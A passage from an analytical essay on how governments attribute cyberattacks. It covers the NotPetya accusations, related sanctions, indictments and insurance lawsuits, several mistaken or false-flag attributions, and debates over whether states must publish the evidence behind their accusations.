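Wright's argument works if each state brings its own evidence, or at least examines its allies' evidence and is prepared to disagree. New Zealand's support added political weight but hardly made the conclusion more certain. An agency can also reach its own assessment by reading another country's intelligence report, so the British, Australian and Canadian statements do not show that three countries had separate sources. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, Kristen Eichensehr observes that governments often use shared intelligence to confirm one another's attributions, which is why these governments tend to be close allies. She thinks such statements would be more credible if they came from a wider range of countries and companies, though governments would have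 to share their intelligence more widely.

Some evidence suggests that the allies did more than sign a common text. Canada's wording was noticeably weaker than Britain's, which suggests that CSE had seen less evidence or was less convinced by it. Canada later became firmer. The Government of Canada's *Canada condemns Russia’s malicious cyber-activity targeting Georgia* (2020) included the use of NotPetya in a series of malicious activities "by Russia", and its *Statement on Russia’s malicious cyber activity affecting Europe and Ukraine* (2022) repeated the accusation. Each government also risked retaliation by accusing Russia, which is modest evidence that it trusted what it had seen or been told.

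### Sanctions and an indictment

Governments gradually made the accusation more specific. Britain's February 2018 statement mentioned only the Russian military, but in October the UK Government's *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks* said that Britain had attributed NotPetya to the GRU in February. By then, the United States had imposed sanctions on Russian organisations that it believed had helped the attackers.

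On 30 July 2020, the European Union used its cyber sanctions for the first time. It froze any assets held in the EU by the Main Centre for Special Technology, a unit of the Russian military, and barred Europeans from providing it with funds. The reasons given included NotPetya and the attacks on Ukraine's power grid. All 27 member states, a much wider group than the Five Eyes, had to agree to the decision, but the EU published only a short summary of its reasons, without technical evidence. Under EU law, such sanctions do not amount to attributing an attack to a foreign state, so the EU imposed them without formally declaring Russia responsible.

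American prosecutors provided more detail on 19 October 2020, when the Justice Department unsealed an indictment of six officers from Unit 74455. Prosecutors alleged that four of them, Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin, had developed parts of NotPetya. Another of the six, Anatoliy Kovalev, had already been charged in the 2018 case about the US election. The indictment also covered attacks on Ukraine's power grid and the 2018 Winter Olympics. Prosecutors put the losses of just three NotPetya victims, a Pennsylvania hospital group, a FedEx subsidiary and a large American drug manufacturer, at nearly $1 billion.

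The indictment named officers in a particular military unit and described what each had allegedly done, which filled the biggest gap in the public case. But as in the DNC case, prosecutors did not publish the evidence that identified each officer, and a trial was unlikely.

### Two companies and a war exclusion

Insurance disputes seemed more likely to test the attribution in court, because companies with a lot of money at stake had a reason to challenge it. Merck said NotPetya had infected more than 40,000 of its computers. The company's "all risks" property insurance excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that NotPetya was such an action by Russia.

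Merck sued in New Jersey, in *Merck v. ACE*. It disputed that the attack was an official act of the Russian state, but also argued that the exclusion would not apply even if it was. In December 2021 the trial judge accepted the second argument, finding that the exclusion referred to traditional forms of warfare. He noted that insurers had kept the old wording even though they knew states carried out cyberattacks.

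An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2023. It held that the exclusion did not cover an attack on a civilian accounting software company and its customers, whether or not a government was behind it. The insurers therefore lost without anyone having to prove who launched NotPetya. They appealed to New Jersey's Supreme Court, but the parties settled in January 2024, shortly before the court was due to hear the case.

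In *Mondelez v. Zurich*, filed in Illinois in 2018, the food company Mondelez sought more than $100 million from its insurer after Zurich cited a similar exclusion. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies, so Zurich might have had to prove Russia's role without access to the secret intelligence. The companies settled in October 2022 on undisclosed terms, and the court never ruled whether Russia was responsible.

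Some insurers have since tried to avoid having to prove attribution. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, a trade body for insurers at Lloyd's of London, published model exclusions for state cyberattacks. Under these clauses, attribution depends mainly on whether the government of the country where the affected computers are located has blamed another state. If Merck's policies had contained such a clause, the White House's four-sentence statement could have helped decide a claim worth over a billion dollars.

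### Comparing the three disputes

The main evidence that people accepted the attribution is that few experts or politicians publicly challenged it. Nobody seems to have measured how many people believed it. Three plausible explanations are that security companies had already published useful evidence, allied governments agreed, and neither American party had much to gain from denying Russia's role. The Sony and DNC cases offer a rough comparison.

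| Case | Detailed private evidence before the official accusation? | Joint attribution at the time? | Stakes in US party politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | Little | No | Low |
| DNC | Yes | No | Very high |
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes | Low |

The evidence published by security companies probably helped. Sceptics could examine ESET's hashes or read Cisco's account of the M.E.Doc server, whereas in the Sony case they had little beyond the FBI's three clues. But CrowdStrike's published evidence did not prevent years of argument about the DNC hack, because technical evidence does little to persuade people who have strong reasons to reject the conclusion.

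The effect of allied agreement is harder to assess. The agreement came almost eight months after the attack, when many specialists already suspected Russia, so it may have confirmed an existing view more than it changed minds. Eichensehr notes that in October 2018 Britain, Australia and New Zealand also blamed Russia for the DNC hack. That did not end the American dispute, but by then people had argued about the case for two years and many had probably made up their minds.

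Party politics best explains why NotPetya caused less argument than the DNC hack. Blaming Russia for attacking Ukrainian businesses did not cast doubt on Trump's victory, as blaming it for the DNC hack could. Trump's own administration, which Axios noted had been reluctant to criticise Russia, also made the NotPetya accusation. His supporters therefore had little reason to suspect a plot against him, and his opponents were already inclined to blame Moscow. But low political stakes are not enough to make people accept a claim, since many specialists disputed the Sony attribution even though it favoured neither party.

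The accusation also matched what people already expected. Russia was backing an armed insurgency in Ukraine, and Ukrainians had blamed it for earlier attacks on their power grid. Egloff, drawing on work by the political scientist Marcus Schulzke, notes that existing hostilities influence whom people blame for a cyberattack. The expectation seems to have been right, but it would have made a mistaken accusation against Russia easier to believe.

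## When have confident attributions been wrong?

In the famous Sony, DNC and NotPetya cases, later evidence supported the claim about who carried out the attack, so they are a poor guide to how often investigators blame the wrong party. The errors below are also a selective sample, because they include only errors that somebody exposed. The most serious involved a shipment of aluminium tubes rather than a cyberattack.

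### Teenagers mistaken for Iraq

In February 1998, intruders broke into at least 11 unclassified US military computer systems while the United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf for a possible war with Iraq. Investigators called the case Solar Sunrise. According to the National Security Archive (2023), which has collected declassified files on the case, investigators suspected Iraq because of the timing and because the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. But anyone who routed an attack through Emirnet would have left the same trace.

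Officials later gave different accounts of how sure they had been. In *America's Fight against Terrorism*, Clarke (1998) said that for several days it was believed that Iraq was trying to cripple the American build-up. He was the White House's counterterrorism coordinator and was asking for money for cyber defence, so he had some reason to tell the story dramatically. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, recalled more doubt. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes him as saying that after about a week officials thought the intruders were probably hackers, but could not be sure because the attack had an overseas element.

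Investigators needed three weeks and orders from nine federal district courts to identify the culprits: two teenagers in California and an older one in Israel, Ehud Tenebaum. The government never publicly accused Iraq. On 25 February, Hamre told reporters that the Pentagon saw no evidence of a connection, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998). The mistake therefore did little damage, but it could have done a great deal if the United States had retaliated in the first few days. In *National Infrastructure Protection* (1998), Michael Vatis, who ran the FBI's new centre for such cases, told senators that it was often impossible at the outset to distinguish vandalism from a strategic attack.

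### An email check in Vermont

On 29 December 2016 the Burlington Electric Department, a small utility in Vermont, received the indicators of compromise that accompanied GRIZZLY STEPPE, the US government's report on Russian hacking. The utility loaded them into its scanning system. The next day an employee checked his Yahoo email, and the system flagged a connection to one of the listed addresses. In *Hear the 'Hacked' Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words* (Hackett, 2017), the utility's general manager said that staff immediately took the computer off the network and alerted the federal authorities.

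That evening the Washington Post, citing anonymous officials, reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. Vermont's governor responded by calling Putin "one of the world's leading thugs", according to Seven Days' *Morning Read* (2017).

Within a few hours, the newspaper corrected its claim that Russia had reached the grid, after the utility pointed out that the laptop was not connected to its grid systems. The claim that Russia was involved at all lasted about three days, partly because the utility had at first said that it had found the Russian-linked malware. By 2 January, investigators were finding evidence that the incident was unrelated to a Russian government operation. *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, explained that other organisations' computers had contacted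 the same address and that the traffic might have been harmless. Investigators found a package of criminal hacking tools on the laptop, but it did not appear to be connected with the Russian operation.

The government's report had warned that some traffic to the listed addresses might be legitimate. The officials who spoke to the newspaper either missed the warning or ignored it.

### The howitzers that Ukraine had not lost

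A week before the Vermont alarm, CrowdStrike, which had investigated the DNC intrusion, published a report on a phone app that Ukrainian soldiers used to aim D-30 howitzers. *Danger Close* (2016) reported that Fancy Bear, one of the two groups CrowdStrike had found at the DNC, had hidden its X-Agent malware in a copy of the app. The malware could have helped Russian forces locate the guns. CrowdStrike added that Ukraine had lost over 80 percent of its D-30s, a higher share than for any other artillery piece.

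The 80 percent figure came from a Russian blogger who had cited the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank that estimates the strength of armed forces worldwide. Nobody at CrowdStrike had asked IISS about it, but journalists at the US broadcaster Voice of America (VOA) did in February 2017. According to VOA's *Think Tank*, IISS said it had lowered its estimate mainly because it had reassessed Ukraine's forces and counted some units elsewhere, and that most of the change dated from before the war. On 23 March, three months after publication, CrowdStrike replaced the figure with combat losses of 15 to 20 percent. It also deleted a sentence suggesting that the malware might have contributed to the losses, according to VOA's *Cyber Firm Rewrites Part of Disputed Russian Hacking Report* (2017). CrowdStrike's original blog post now has a correction at the top,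 but the 80 percent figure is still in the text below it.

The retraction concerned the damage, and CrowdStrike still maintains that Fancy Bear infected the app. Ukraine's defence ministry denied that too. Some later evidence supports the company's wider view of the group. Associated Press' *Russia hackers pursued Putin foes, not just US Democrats* analysed a list of targets that Fancy Bear had accidentally exposed. The list included at least 545 accounts in Ukraine, some belonging to military officers, but it covers attempts to break into email, so it can't confirm that anyone tampered with the app.

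The error mattered to the DNC case because CrowdStrike had presented the app as further evidence that Fancy Bear worked for the GRU. CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch asked on television who would want to hack both the Democrats and Ukrainian artillerymen. His argument depends on the app having been infected, not on how many guns were lost, so the correction does not undermine it. But the error gave readers good reason to wonder what else the company had not checked.

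### Two attacks made to look like someone else's

In April 2015 attackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist propaganda on its website. A group calling itself the Cyber Caliphate claimed responsibility in the name of Islamic State. This deception misled the French authorities at first, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of TV5 Monde*. The claim was easy to believe because gunmen had murdered staff of the Paris magazine Charlie Hebdo three months earlier, and the Cyber Caliphate name had appeared that January when somebody took over the US Central Command's Twitter account.

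*France TV cyberattack probe focusing on Russian hackers* (2015) reported that by 9 June, two months after the attack, French police were concentrating on APT28, another name for Fancy Bear. The security company FireEye had found that the Cyber Caliphate's website shared a block of internet addresses, a registrar and a name server (the machine that directs visitors to a site) with APT28, according to IBTimes UK's *Russian Hackers blamed for TV5 Monde cyberattack*. This evidence connected APT28 with the claim of responsibility itself. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Pegged for ‘Cyber Caliphate’ Attack on TV5Monde* reported that investigators had also found that somebody had typed the code in Cyrillic during Moscow office hours, though these are weaker clues.

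Rik Ferguson of the security company Trend Micro was not persuaded. He told The Register that two unrelated groups had probably broken into TV5Monde, one made up of Russian spies and the other of activists. France did not formally blame the GRU until 29 April 2025, ten years after the attack. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) mentions TV5Monde in part of one sentence and gives no evidence about the attack.

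The attackers behind the Olympic Destroyer malware set out to deceive specialists. The malware knocked out Wi-Fi, display screens and the official website at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Within weeks, researchers had found signs of different culprits. The Israeli company Intezer saw links to Chinese groups, Cisco Talos noticed techniques that resembled NotPetya's, and Recorded Future found similarities with the work of Lazarus, the usual name for the North Korean hackers blamed for the Sony attack.

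Kaspersky had what looked like the best clue. Programs can contain a hidden record of the software tools used to build them, and the record in Olympic Destroyer's wiping component matched Lazarus perfectly and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection. *The Olympic False Flag* reports that Kaspersky's researchers preliminarily concluded that Lazarus was responsible.

But some of the researchers had doubts. The methods were unlike Lazarus's, and the North Korean leader's sister had attended the ceremony. They rechecked the record by hand and found that somebody had forged it, because it did not match the code it was attached to. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reported this on 8 March, four weeks after the attack. Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat* (2018) noted that such forgeries can also undermine confidence in security researchers.

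Meanwhile, two anonymous US officials had told the Washington Post that Russian military spies were responsible. Kaspersky dismissed such stories as rumours, fairly objecting that they contained nothing anyone could verify. The officials nevertheless seem to have been right. Britain publicly blamed Russia on 19 October 2020, in a statement cited by CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, and American prosecutors charged GRU officers the same day. In this case, the officials' unsupported claim was a better guide than the evidence outsiders could examine, which had been planted to fool them.

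### Iraq's aluminium tubes

Schneier compared the FBI's secret evidence about Sony with the claims about Iraqi weapons, the best-documented American failure of this kind. Two official inquiries reconstructed that failure, one by the Senate Intelligence Committee, which reported in July 2004, and one by a presidential commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, which reported in March 2005.

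In early 2001, US intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes made of a very strong aluminium alloy. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, need tubes that can spin extremely fast without breaking apart. Small artillery rockets also need strong tubes. Everybody agreed on what Iraq was buying, but they disagreed about whether it was for centrifuges or rockets.

On 10 April 2001 the CIA reported that the tubes had "little use other than for a uranium enrichment program". The Energy Department, which runs the government's nuclear laboratories and had its leading centrifuge specialists, disagreed the next day. It thought the tubes were more likely meant for conventional weapons, and in May it pointed out that Iraq had bought similar tubes for rockets before. The tubes were 81 millimetres across, the same width as a rocket Iraq already made. They were too narrow for a centrifuge,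 and their walls were much too thick.

The CIA's analysts replied that Iraq might have planned to adapt the tubes, and that it had demanded a precision that seemed excessive for a cheap rocket. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialised in conventional weapons, supported them and judged it very unlikely that the tubes were meant for rockets. The Robb-Silberman commission severely criticised the centre for not properly researching how comparable rockets were built.

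In October 2002 the agencies set out their views in a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of report they produce. Most of them treated the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The Energy Department disagreed about the tubes but accepted on other grounds that the programme had probably restarted. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted both that the tubes were meant for the programme and that the programme had restarted.

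By then the public had heard a much simpler account from Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, who said on CNN on 8 September that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Newspapers reported some of the dissent that month, and the unclassified version of the estimate acknowledged that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. But it did not name the agencies that disagreed, so readers couldn't know that the sceptics included the government's own centrifuge experts. The Senate committee concluded that the agencies had misrepresented their judgments to the public by removing caveats from this version.

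The secretary of state, Colin Powell, was more open when he addressed the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He said that experts disagreed about the tubes, but he found it odd that Iraq wanted them made far more precisely than the United States required for comparable rockets. His own department's analysts had told him before the speech that the comparison was wrong, because the American Mark 66 rocket used the same alloy and had similar tolerances.

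UN nuclear inspectors, who had returned to Iraq in November, reported on 7 March that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. The invasion began less than two weeks later. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to look for the weapons, also concluded that rockets best explained the purchase. The US government took more than three years to accept this explanation, which the Energy Department had suggested within a day.

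The Robb-Silberman commission found the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons. It found no case in which political pressure had changed analysts' judgments, though it accepted that they had worked in an atmosphere that discouraged scepticism. The commission had no authority to examine how politicians used the intelligence. The Senate committee examined this in 2008 and found that leaders' statements about a nuclear programme had generally matched what the agencies believed but had not conveyed how much the agencies disagreed among themselves.

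### What separates the errors from the cases that held up?

Some of these mistakes happened because people rushed. The Vermont story appeared on the day of the alert, and the researchers who first examined Olympic Destroyer published within days. But the FBI blamed North Korea less than four weeks after the attack on Sony became visible, and later evidence has supported that attribution. Analysts had about 18 months to argue over the tubes before the estimate and still got them wrong. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for evidence that could overturn the conclusion, as Kaspersky's researchers did.

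Reliance on a single clue is a better warning sign. The Vermont alarm depended on one internet address, the howitzer claim on one statistic and the case against Lazarus largely on one forged record. The case that Iraq had nuclear ambitions depended heavily on the tubes, though there was other evidence. By contrast, the case against the GRU over the DNC eventually combined malware, payments, search records and messages. But outsiders may not know how many kinds of evidence a government has. The FBI's public case on Sony looked as weak as some of the mistaken ones because the better evidence was secret.

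The effect of political demand is harder to assess. The Bush administration was arguing for a war when it publicised the tubes, and the Vermont story broke the day after Obama punished Russia for hacking. Yet the DNC attribution was also politically charged, and its claims about the GRU have held up well. Its weakest part was the judgment that Putin had aspired to help Trump, which also had the greatest political consequences. Political demand seems to do the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about intentions usually is.

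The errors also differed in whether doubts reached the public in time. Hamre's remark about Iraq in 1998 made it harder to build a case for retaliation. In 2002, readers learned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but not who they were or why they disagreed. The 2017 assessment falls in between, since it disclosed the NSA's lower confidence but not the reasons for it. A dissent is much more useful when readers know who holds it and what it is based on.

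### The missing error rate

No government formally accused the wrong state in any of the five hacking cases. The mistakes came from private suspicions, leaks, company reports and a false claim of responsibility. This may be because governments are careful before they make a formal accusation, or because their mistakes rarely come to light.

Nobody can say which is closer to the truth, because no reliable error rate for public attributions exists. Calculating one would require a full list of attributions and an independent way to find out who was responsible for each attack. Rupp and Paulus made a start on the list with their 164 statements, but they did not set out to establish which were correct. The second requirement is the main obstacle, because denials prove little, trials are rare, and new evidence often comes from the government that made the accusation.

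Solar Sunrise was unusually easy to settle because two of the culprits lived in California, where the FBI could reach them. The United States settled the question of Iraq's aluminum tubes after invading the country and searching it. Investigators will seldom get that kind of access to a Russian or North Korean intelligence service.

A short record of known errors is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose a tenth of the 164 statements were wrong and one error in twenty became public. About 16 statements would be wrong, and the public would probably know of one at most. Both rates are invented, but the real ones are unknown, and the public would also probably know of one error at most if the error rate were much lower.

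Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as an error. CrowdStrike may have been right about the infected app but was wrong about the howitzers. An accuser might identify the right hackers but the wrong sponsor, or the right government but the wrong motive. Confidence levels do not solve the problem, because outsiders cannot check how often agencies' high-confidence judgments are right, and the agencies can check only the cases in which they eventually learn the answer.

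## Who can check an attribution whose evidence is secret?

Without an error rate, the best protection against a mistaken attribution is to have someone outside the accusing agency examine the evidence in each case. Those who could do this differ in what they can see, whom they can force to cooperate and how much they can tell the public.

| Checker | Can see | Can compel | Can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
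| Courts | Evidence in a case, including secrets shown to the judge | Disclosure to the defence, or the charges may fail | Evidence used in open court, and a reasoned ruling |
| Legislators with clearances | Classified reports and the officials who wrote them | Testimony and documents, though agencies can resist | Conclusions, usually after officials remove secrets |
| Security companies | Clients' networks and their own malware collections | Nothing | Whatever clients and business interests allow |
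| Universities | Public data and whatever victims hand over | Nothing | Almost anything they find |
| Allied states | Their own intelligence and what the accuser shares | Nothing, but they can withhold support | A statement, often without evidence |

### Charges that nobody answers in court

Courts have the strongest powers to check secret evidence, but foreign intelligence officers almost never appear before them. To charge such officers, US prosecutors need only persuade a grand jury, a panel of citizens that meets in private and does not hear a defence. The jurors have to find probable cause, which the Supreme Court has called "not a high bar".

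*The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020) suggests that the United States may issue these indictments mainly to tell foreign governments what it considers unacceptable. That would help explain why they contain far more detail than a grand jury needs. Names, ranks and dates make an accusation more convincing abroad, and prosecutors who expect no trial don't have to explain how they got those details. No defence lawyer has cross-examined the investigators who identified Park Jin Hyok or the GRU officers.

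The indictment process may still impose some discipline. A Justice Department official whom Eichensehr quotes said the department brings such charges only when it could prove them beyond reasonable doubt with admissible evidence, but nobody outside the department can check whether prosecutors follow this policy. In Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice described the charges in an indictment as one party's allegations, which in general deserve no weight. Economic sanctions need even less support than indictments, because the US Treasury requires only a "reasonable basis" for them and judges rarely second-guess its decisions.

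### What happens to secrets at a trial

If a defendant does appear, the Classified Information Procedures Act governs how the court handles secret evidence. Congress passed it in 1980 to deal with "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial unless prosecutors drop the case. It works roughly like this:

1. Prosecutors can privately ask the judge to let them remove classified details from documents they owe the defence. They can also offer a summary, or admit the facts that the documents would tend to prove.
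2. A defendant who wants to use classified information must tell the prosecutors beforehand.
3. The judge decides, in a closed hearing if necessary, whether the information is relevant and admissible.
4. If it is, prosecutors can propose a substitute. The judge accepts it only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to mount a defence.
5. If no substitute is good enough and the attorney general still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the case, drop some charges or rule against the government on the disputed point.

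The act therefore lets a judge see secrets that the public cannot, but it does not let prosecutors convict someone on evidence hidden from the jury. In the invented port case, prosecutors who wanted to use the recording of the hacker's superior would have to declassify enough of it for the jurors to judge. They might leave it out and prove only that the man wiped the files, since ordinary hacking charges don't require proof that a state was involved. A conviction would then confirm that he did it but leave the accusation against Varnia's defence ministry untested. Economic espionage is an exception, because prosecutors have to prove that the accused meant to benefit a foreign government or knew that the theft would.

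### The defendant that turned up

One Russian defendant did answer American charges over the 2016 election. In February 2018 Mueller charged 13 Russians and three companies over a campaign that used fake American social media accounts. One of the companies, Concord Management and Consulting, belonged to the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin and had allegedly funded the campaign. Because a company cannot go to prison, Concord could hire American lawyers and plead not guilty while Prigozhin stayed in Russia.

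Concord gained the right to see evidence by appearing in court. In January 2019 prosecutors told the court that somebody had mixed files they had given the defence with other documents and published them, apparently to discredit the investigation.

The case also led a judge to restrict public accusations against a state, which courts rarely do. The indictment did not allege that the Russian government was behind the campaign, but Mueller's report and the attorney general, William Barr, publicly linked the two. In a ruling released in July 2019, Judge Dabney Friedrich found that these statements went beyond the charges and that such statements could prejudice a jury. She told the US government to stop making them but did not decide whether the link existed.

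Prosecutors dropped the case against Concord in March 2020, shortly before the trial. They said the company was using the court to obtain information while not properly complying with subpoenas, and that a conviction would bring no meaningful punishment. They also said a classification decision had weakened the evidence they could present. The public can't tell how much each reason mattered.

The dismissal did not show that the allegation was false. Prigozhin said in November 2022 that he had interfered in American elections, and three months later that he had founded the Internet Research Agency, the organisation accused of running the fake accounts. But he was a habitual self-promoter, so his statements are weaker evidence than a verdict would have been. Concord had little to lose by demanding evidence, and the government could drop the case when disclosure became more harmful. A court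 can check an attribution based on secret evidence only if both sides are willing to go through with the trial.

### Cleared legislators

Legislators on an intelligence committee can check an attribution without waiting for a defendant to appear in court. They can read the classified file and question the analysts who wrote it, as US senators did before endorsing the 2017 assessment in 2020. They also vote on the agencies' budgets, which gives officials a reason to cooperate.

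The main weakness of checks by legislative committees is that the public may not see the findings. Both houses of Congress have procedures for releasing classified information over a president's objection, but they have been very reluctant to use them. In Britain, the prime minister can require Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee to leave material out of its reports. The committee sent its completed report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but it did not appear until July 2020. A general election had taken place seven months earlier, so voters could not read the report before they voted.

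### Companies and universities

Eichensehr notes that security companies usually publish sooner than governments and give more technical detail. They also name attackers that governments prefer not to name. After hackers stole security clearance records on 21.5 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, CrowdStrike blamed China, but Washington never formally did. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese", since American spies would have taken the same opportunity.

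But that accusation and part of Mandiant's report on Unit 61398 both reportedly relied on technical information from the US government. A company's agreement with officials is weaker confirmation than it looks when those officials supplied the information. Most of the companies that accuse governments are also American.

In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff (2019) argues that commercial incentives and political bias together distort the public's picture of who attacks whom. He thinks universities could partly correct this because they are committed to independence and to showing how they reach their conclusions. But he adds that they would first have to get better at working across disciplines and institutions, and with people outside academia.

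In 2016, for example, the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab accused the United Arab Emirates of trying to spy on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist. Mansoor had received suspicious text messages and forwarded them to the researchers, who could then study the spyware themselves. Their method depended on a victim willing to share the evidence, and no university could have obtained the DNC's servers or the NSA's intercepts that way. Academics are better placed to test published evidence and track the accuracy of past accusations than to settle a new case that depends on secret evidence.

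Kuerbis, Badiei and colleagues note in *Understanding transnational attribution* that private investigators may also have no incentive to name a culprit and no power to make it face consequences.

### An ally's word

Allied governments are the only outsiders who might have their own intercepts. In October 2018 the Netherlands accused GRU officers of trying to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Dutch intelligence had caught the officers in the country, so it could add its own evidence to the wider case Western governments were making against the GRU.

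Support from an ally often means less, as New Zealand's did over NotPetya. The Czech foreign ministry joined several governments in blaming Russia for a 2019 cyberattack on Georgia. It was unusually frank in admitting that it did not have "the primary forensic evidence", but said it had no reason to doubt its allies. In a chapter of *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), Ariel Levite and June Lee write that some reluctant allies make accusations out of deference to American requests.

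### Does a government have to publish its evidence?

The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands all say that international law does not require a state to disclose the evidence behind an attribution. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, set out the American position in November 2016, calling disclosure a "policy choice". Jeremy Wright took the same view for Britain in 2018, and France and the Netherlands followed in 2019.

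In 2015, a UN group of government experts that included Americans, Britons, Russians and Chinese seemed to ask for more when it agreed that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". But the group did not say how much evidence that would take, or whether the accuser had to make it public. China and Russia have continued to press the point, which is in their interest because they are often accused.

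Eichensehr accepts that the four Western governments are probably right that current law does not require them to publish evidence, at least for operations less serious than an armed attack. A practice becomes binding international law when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it. Western governments often publish some evidence, but by insisting that they do so voluntarily, they prevent the practice from becoming an obligation.

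A permanent UN forum now deals with this question. A working group agreed to create it in July 2025 after four years of talks, according to Meyer (2026) in *Global Cyber Security*. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, held its organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive meeting in July. At that meeting, Russia called for legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, announced that the mechanism's thematic groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December.

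These talks look unlikely to produce a strict rule on evidence. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) describes the new body as the product of hard compromises between deeply divided states. States reached those compromises by consensus, and a strict rule would need the agreement of governments that reject a duty to publish evidence. The mechanism is also a forum for negotiation between governments and has no investigators of its own to examine a disputed attack.

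### The case for evidence that others can cross-check

Eichensehr wants the four governments to change their position. She proposes that a state that publicly blames another for a cyberattack should have to release enough evidence for outsiders to cross-check the claim, for example by repeating the analysis or combining the published evidence with something they already know. She compares the standard to a "verifiable preponderance", meaning that the accusation should be more likely true than not and others should be able to see why. A state could still keep an attack secret or decline to name a culprit. The gravest accusations, such as those used to justify military force, would have to meet a higher standard.

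Eichensehr's main argument concerns the rules that accusations help create. Suppose a city in State A loses power, and A falsely blames a cyberattack by State B without giving evidence. B has no evidence to refute. A can then cite the imaginary attack as proof that states treat power grids as fair targets, and attack one itself. If the law required evidence, other governments would have a reason to disregard A's claim. Eichensehr also expects investigators to be more careful when they know others will check their work.

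Eichensehr answers the objection that disclosure exposes sources by arguing that companies have published detailed attributions without using secret evidence, and that governments could draw on their work. If a government can't meet the standard without losing a valuable source, she would rather it stayed silent. She accepts that this might mean fewer accusations, because she thinks a few credible ones are more useful than many doubtful ones.

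This answer works better for some parts of an attribution than for others. Other companies could check CrowdStrike's analysis of the DNC malware, and Eichensehr treats that as a success, but they were mainly checking which group of hackers had broken in. Outsiders could not check most of the later evidence tying that group to the GRU. Under a strict version of her rule, a government might be able to name only the group of hackers, not the state behind it, unless it revealed the intercept it most wants to protect.

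The Olympic Destroyer case supports both sides. Kaspersky exposed the forged clue by examining the malware, which supports Eichensehr's case for cross-checking. But her rule would have discouraged governments from formally blaming Russia at that stage, even though they would have been right.

The rule also faces practical objections. Poorer countries would find it harder to gather publishable evidence, so Eichensehr wants an international body to help them. She acknowledges that evidence can be fake. No court would routinely decide whether a government had published enough, so rival states would probably disagree about that as well. The rule would still make it easier to see when an accuser had offered no evidence.

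### China's complaints and its own accusations

Chinese scholars have taken up part of Eichensehr's argument in the law chapter of the volume by Levite and colleagues, a joint project of Chinese and American think tanks. They criticise "ill-substantiated" attributions and endorse cross-checking, but set a higher bar, asking accusers by default for clear and convincing evidence. They also propose that a state should have to consult the accused privately, within a time limit, before going public, and should bear some responsibility if its accusation is wrong.

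Lu Chuanying, one of the volume's editors, also accuses the United States of hypocrisy for denouncing Chinese spying while defending its own right to spy, and for never admitting its part in Stuxnet. Lu cites a 2018 Bloomberg report that China had planted spying hardware in Supermicro's products, which Apple denied in a letter to Congress. The example shows why readers should be wary of thinly sourced stories, but journalists made that accusation, not the US government. Lu's criticism of double standards is fair, but it has no bearing on whether a particular accusation is true.

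Lu wrote in 2022 that Beijing had made almost no public attributions of its own, but that soon changed. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports about Volt Typhoon, a group that Microsoft and the Five Eyes had accused of breaking into American infrastructure for the Chinese state. The centre claimed that US agencies had invented the story to win money and powers from Congress. But in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting with Americans in Geneva the previous December. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so outsiders can't verify its account either.

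China also began to accuse the United States of specific attacks:

- In December 2024 its computer emergency team, CNCERT, blamed US intelligence for stealing secrets from two Chinese technology organisations. A month later it published server addresses, and said the hackers had kept American office hours and stopped for American holidays.
- In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people as NSA agents and offered a reward for information about them. They accused the three of attacking systems used for the Asian Winter Games, but did not publish evidence showing how they had identified them.
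- In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time. CNCERT released a technical report comparing the attackers' tools with known NSA software.

Some of these accusations may well be true, because the NSA's job includes breaking into foreign networks. Researchers can check some technical details, but hackers can fake the office hours they appear to keep. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers also published many of the NSA's tools in 2016 and 2017, so resemblance to those tools no longer identifies the attacker. The Harbin accusation falls well short of the standard that Chinese critics set for Washington. Like an American indictment of foreign officers, it names suspects who are unlikely to stand trial, but it gives outsiders less detail to examine.

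### Why there is no central investigator

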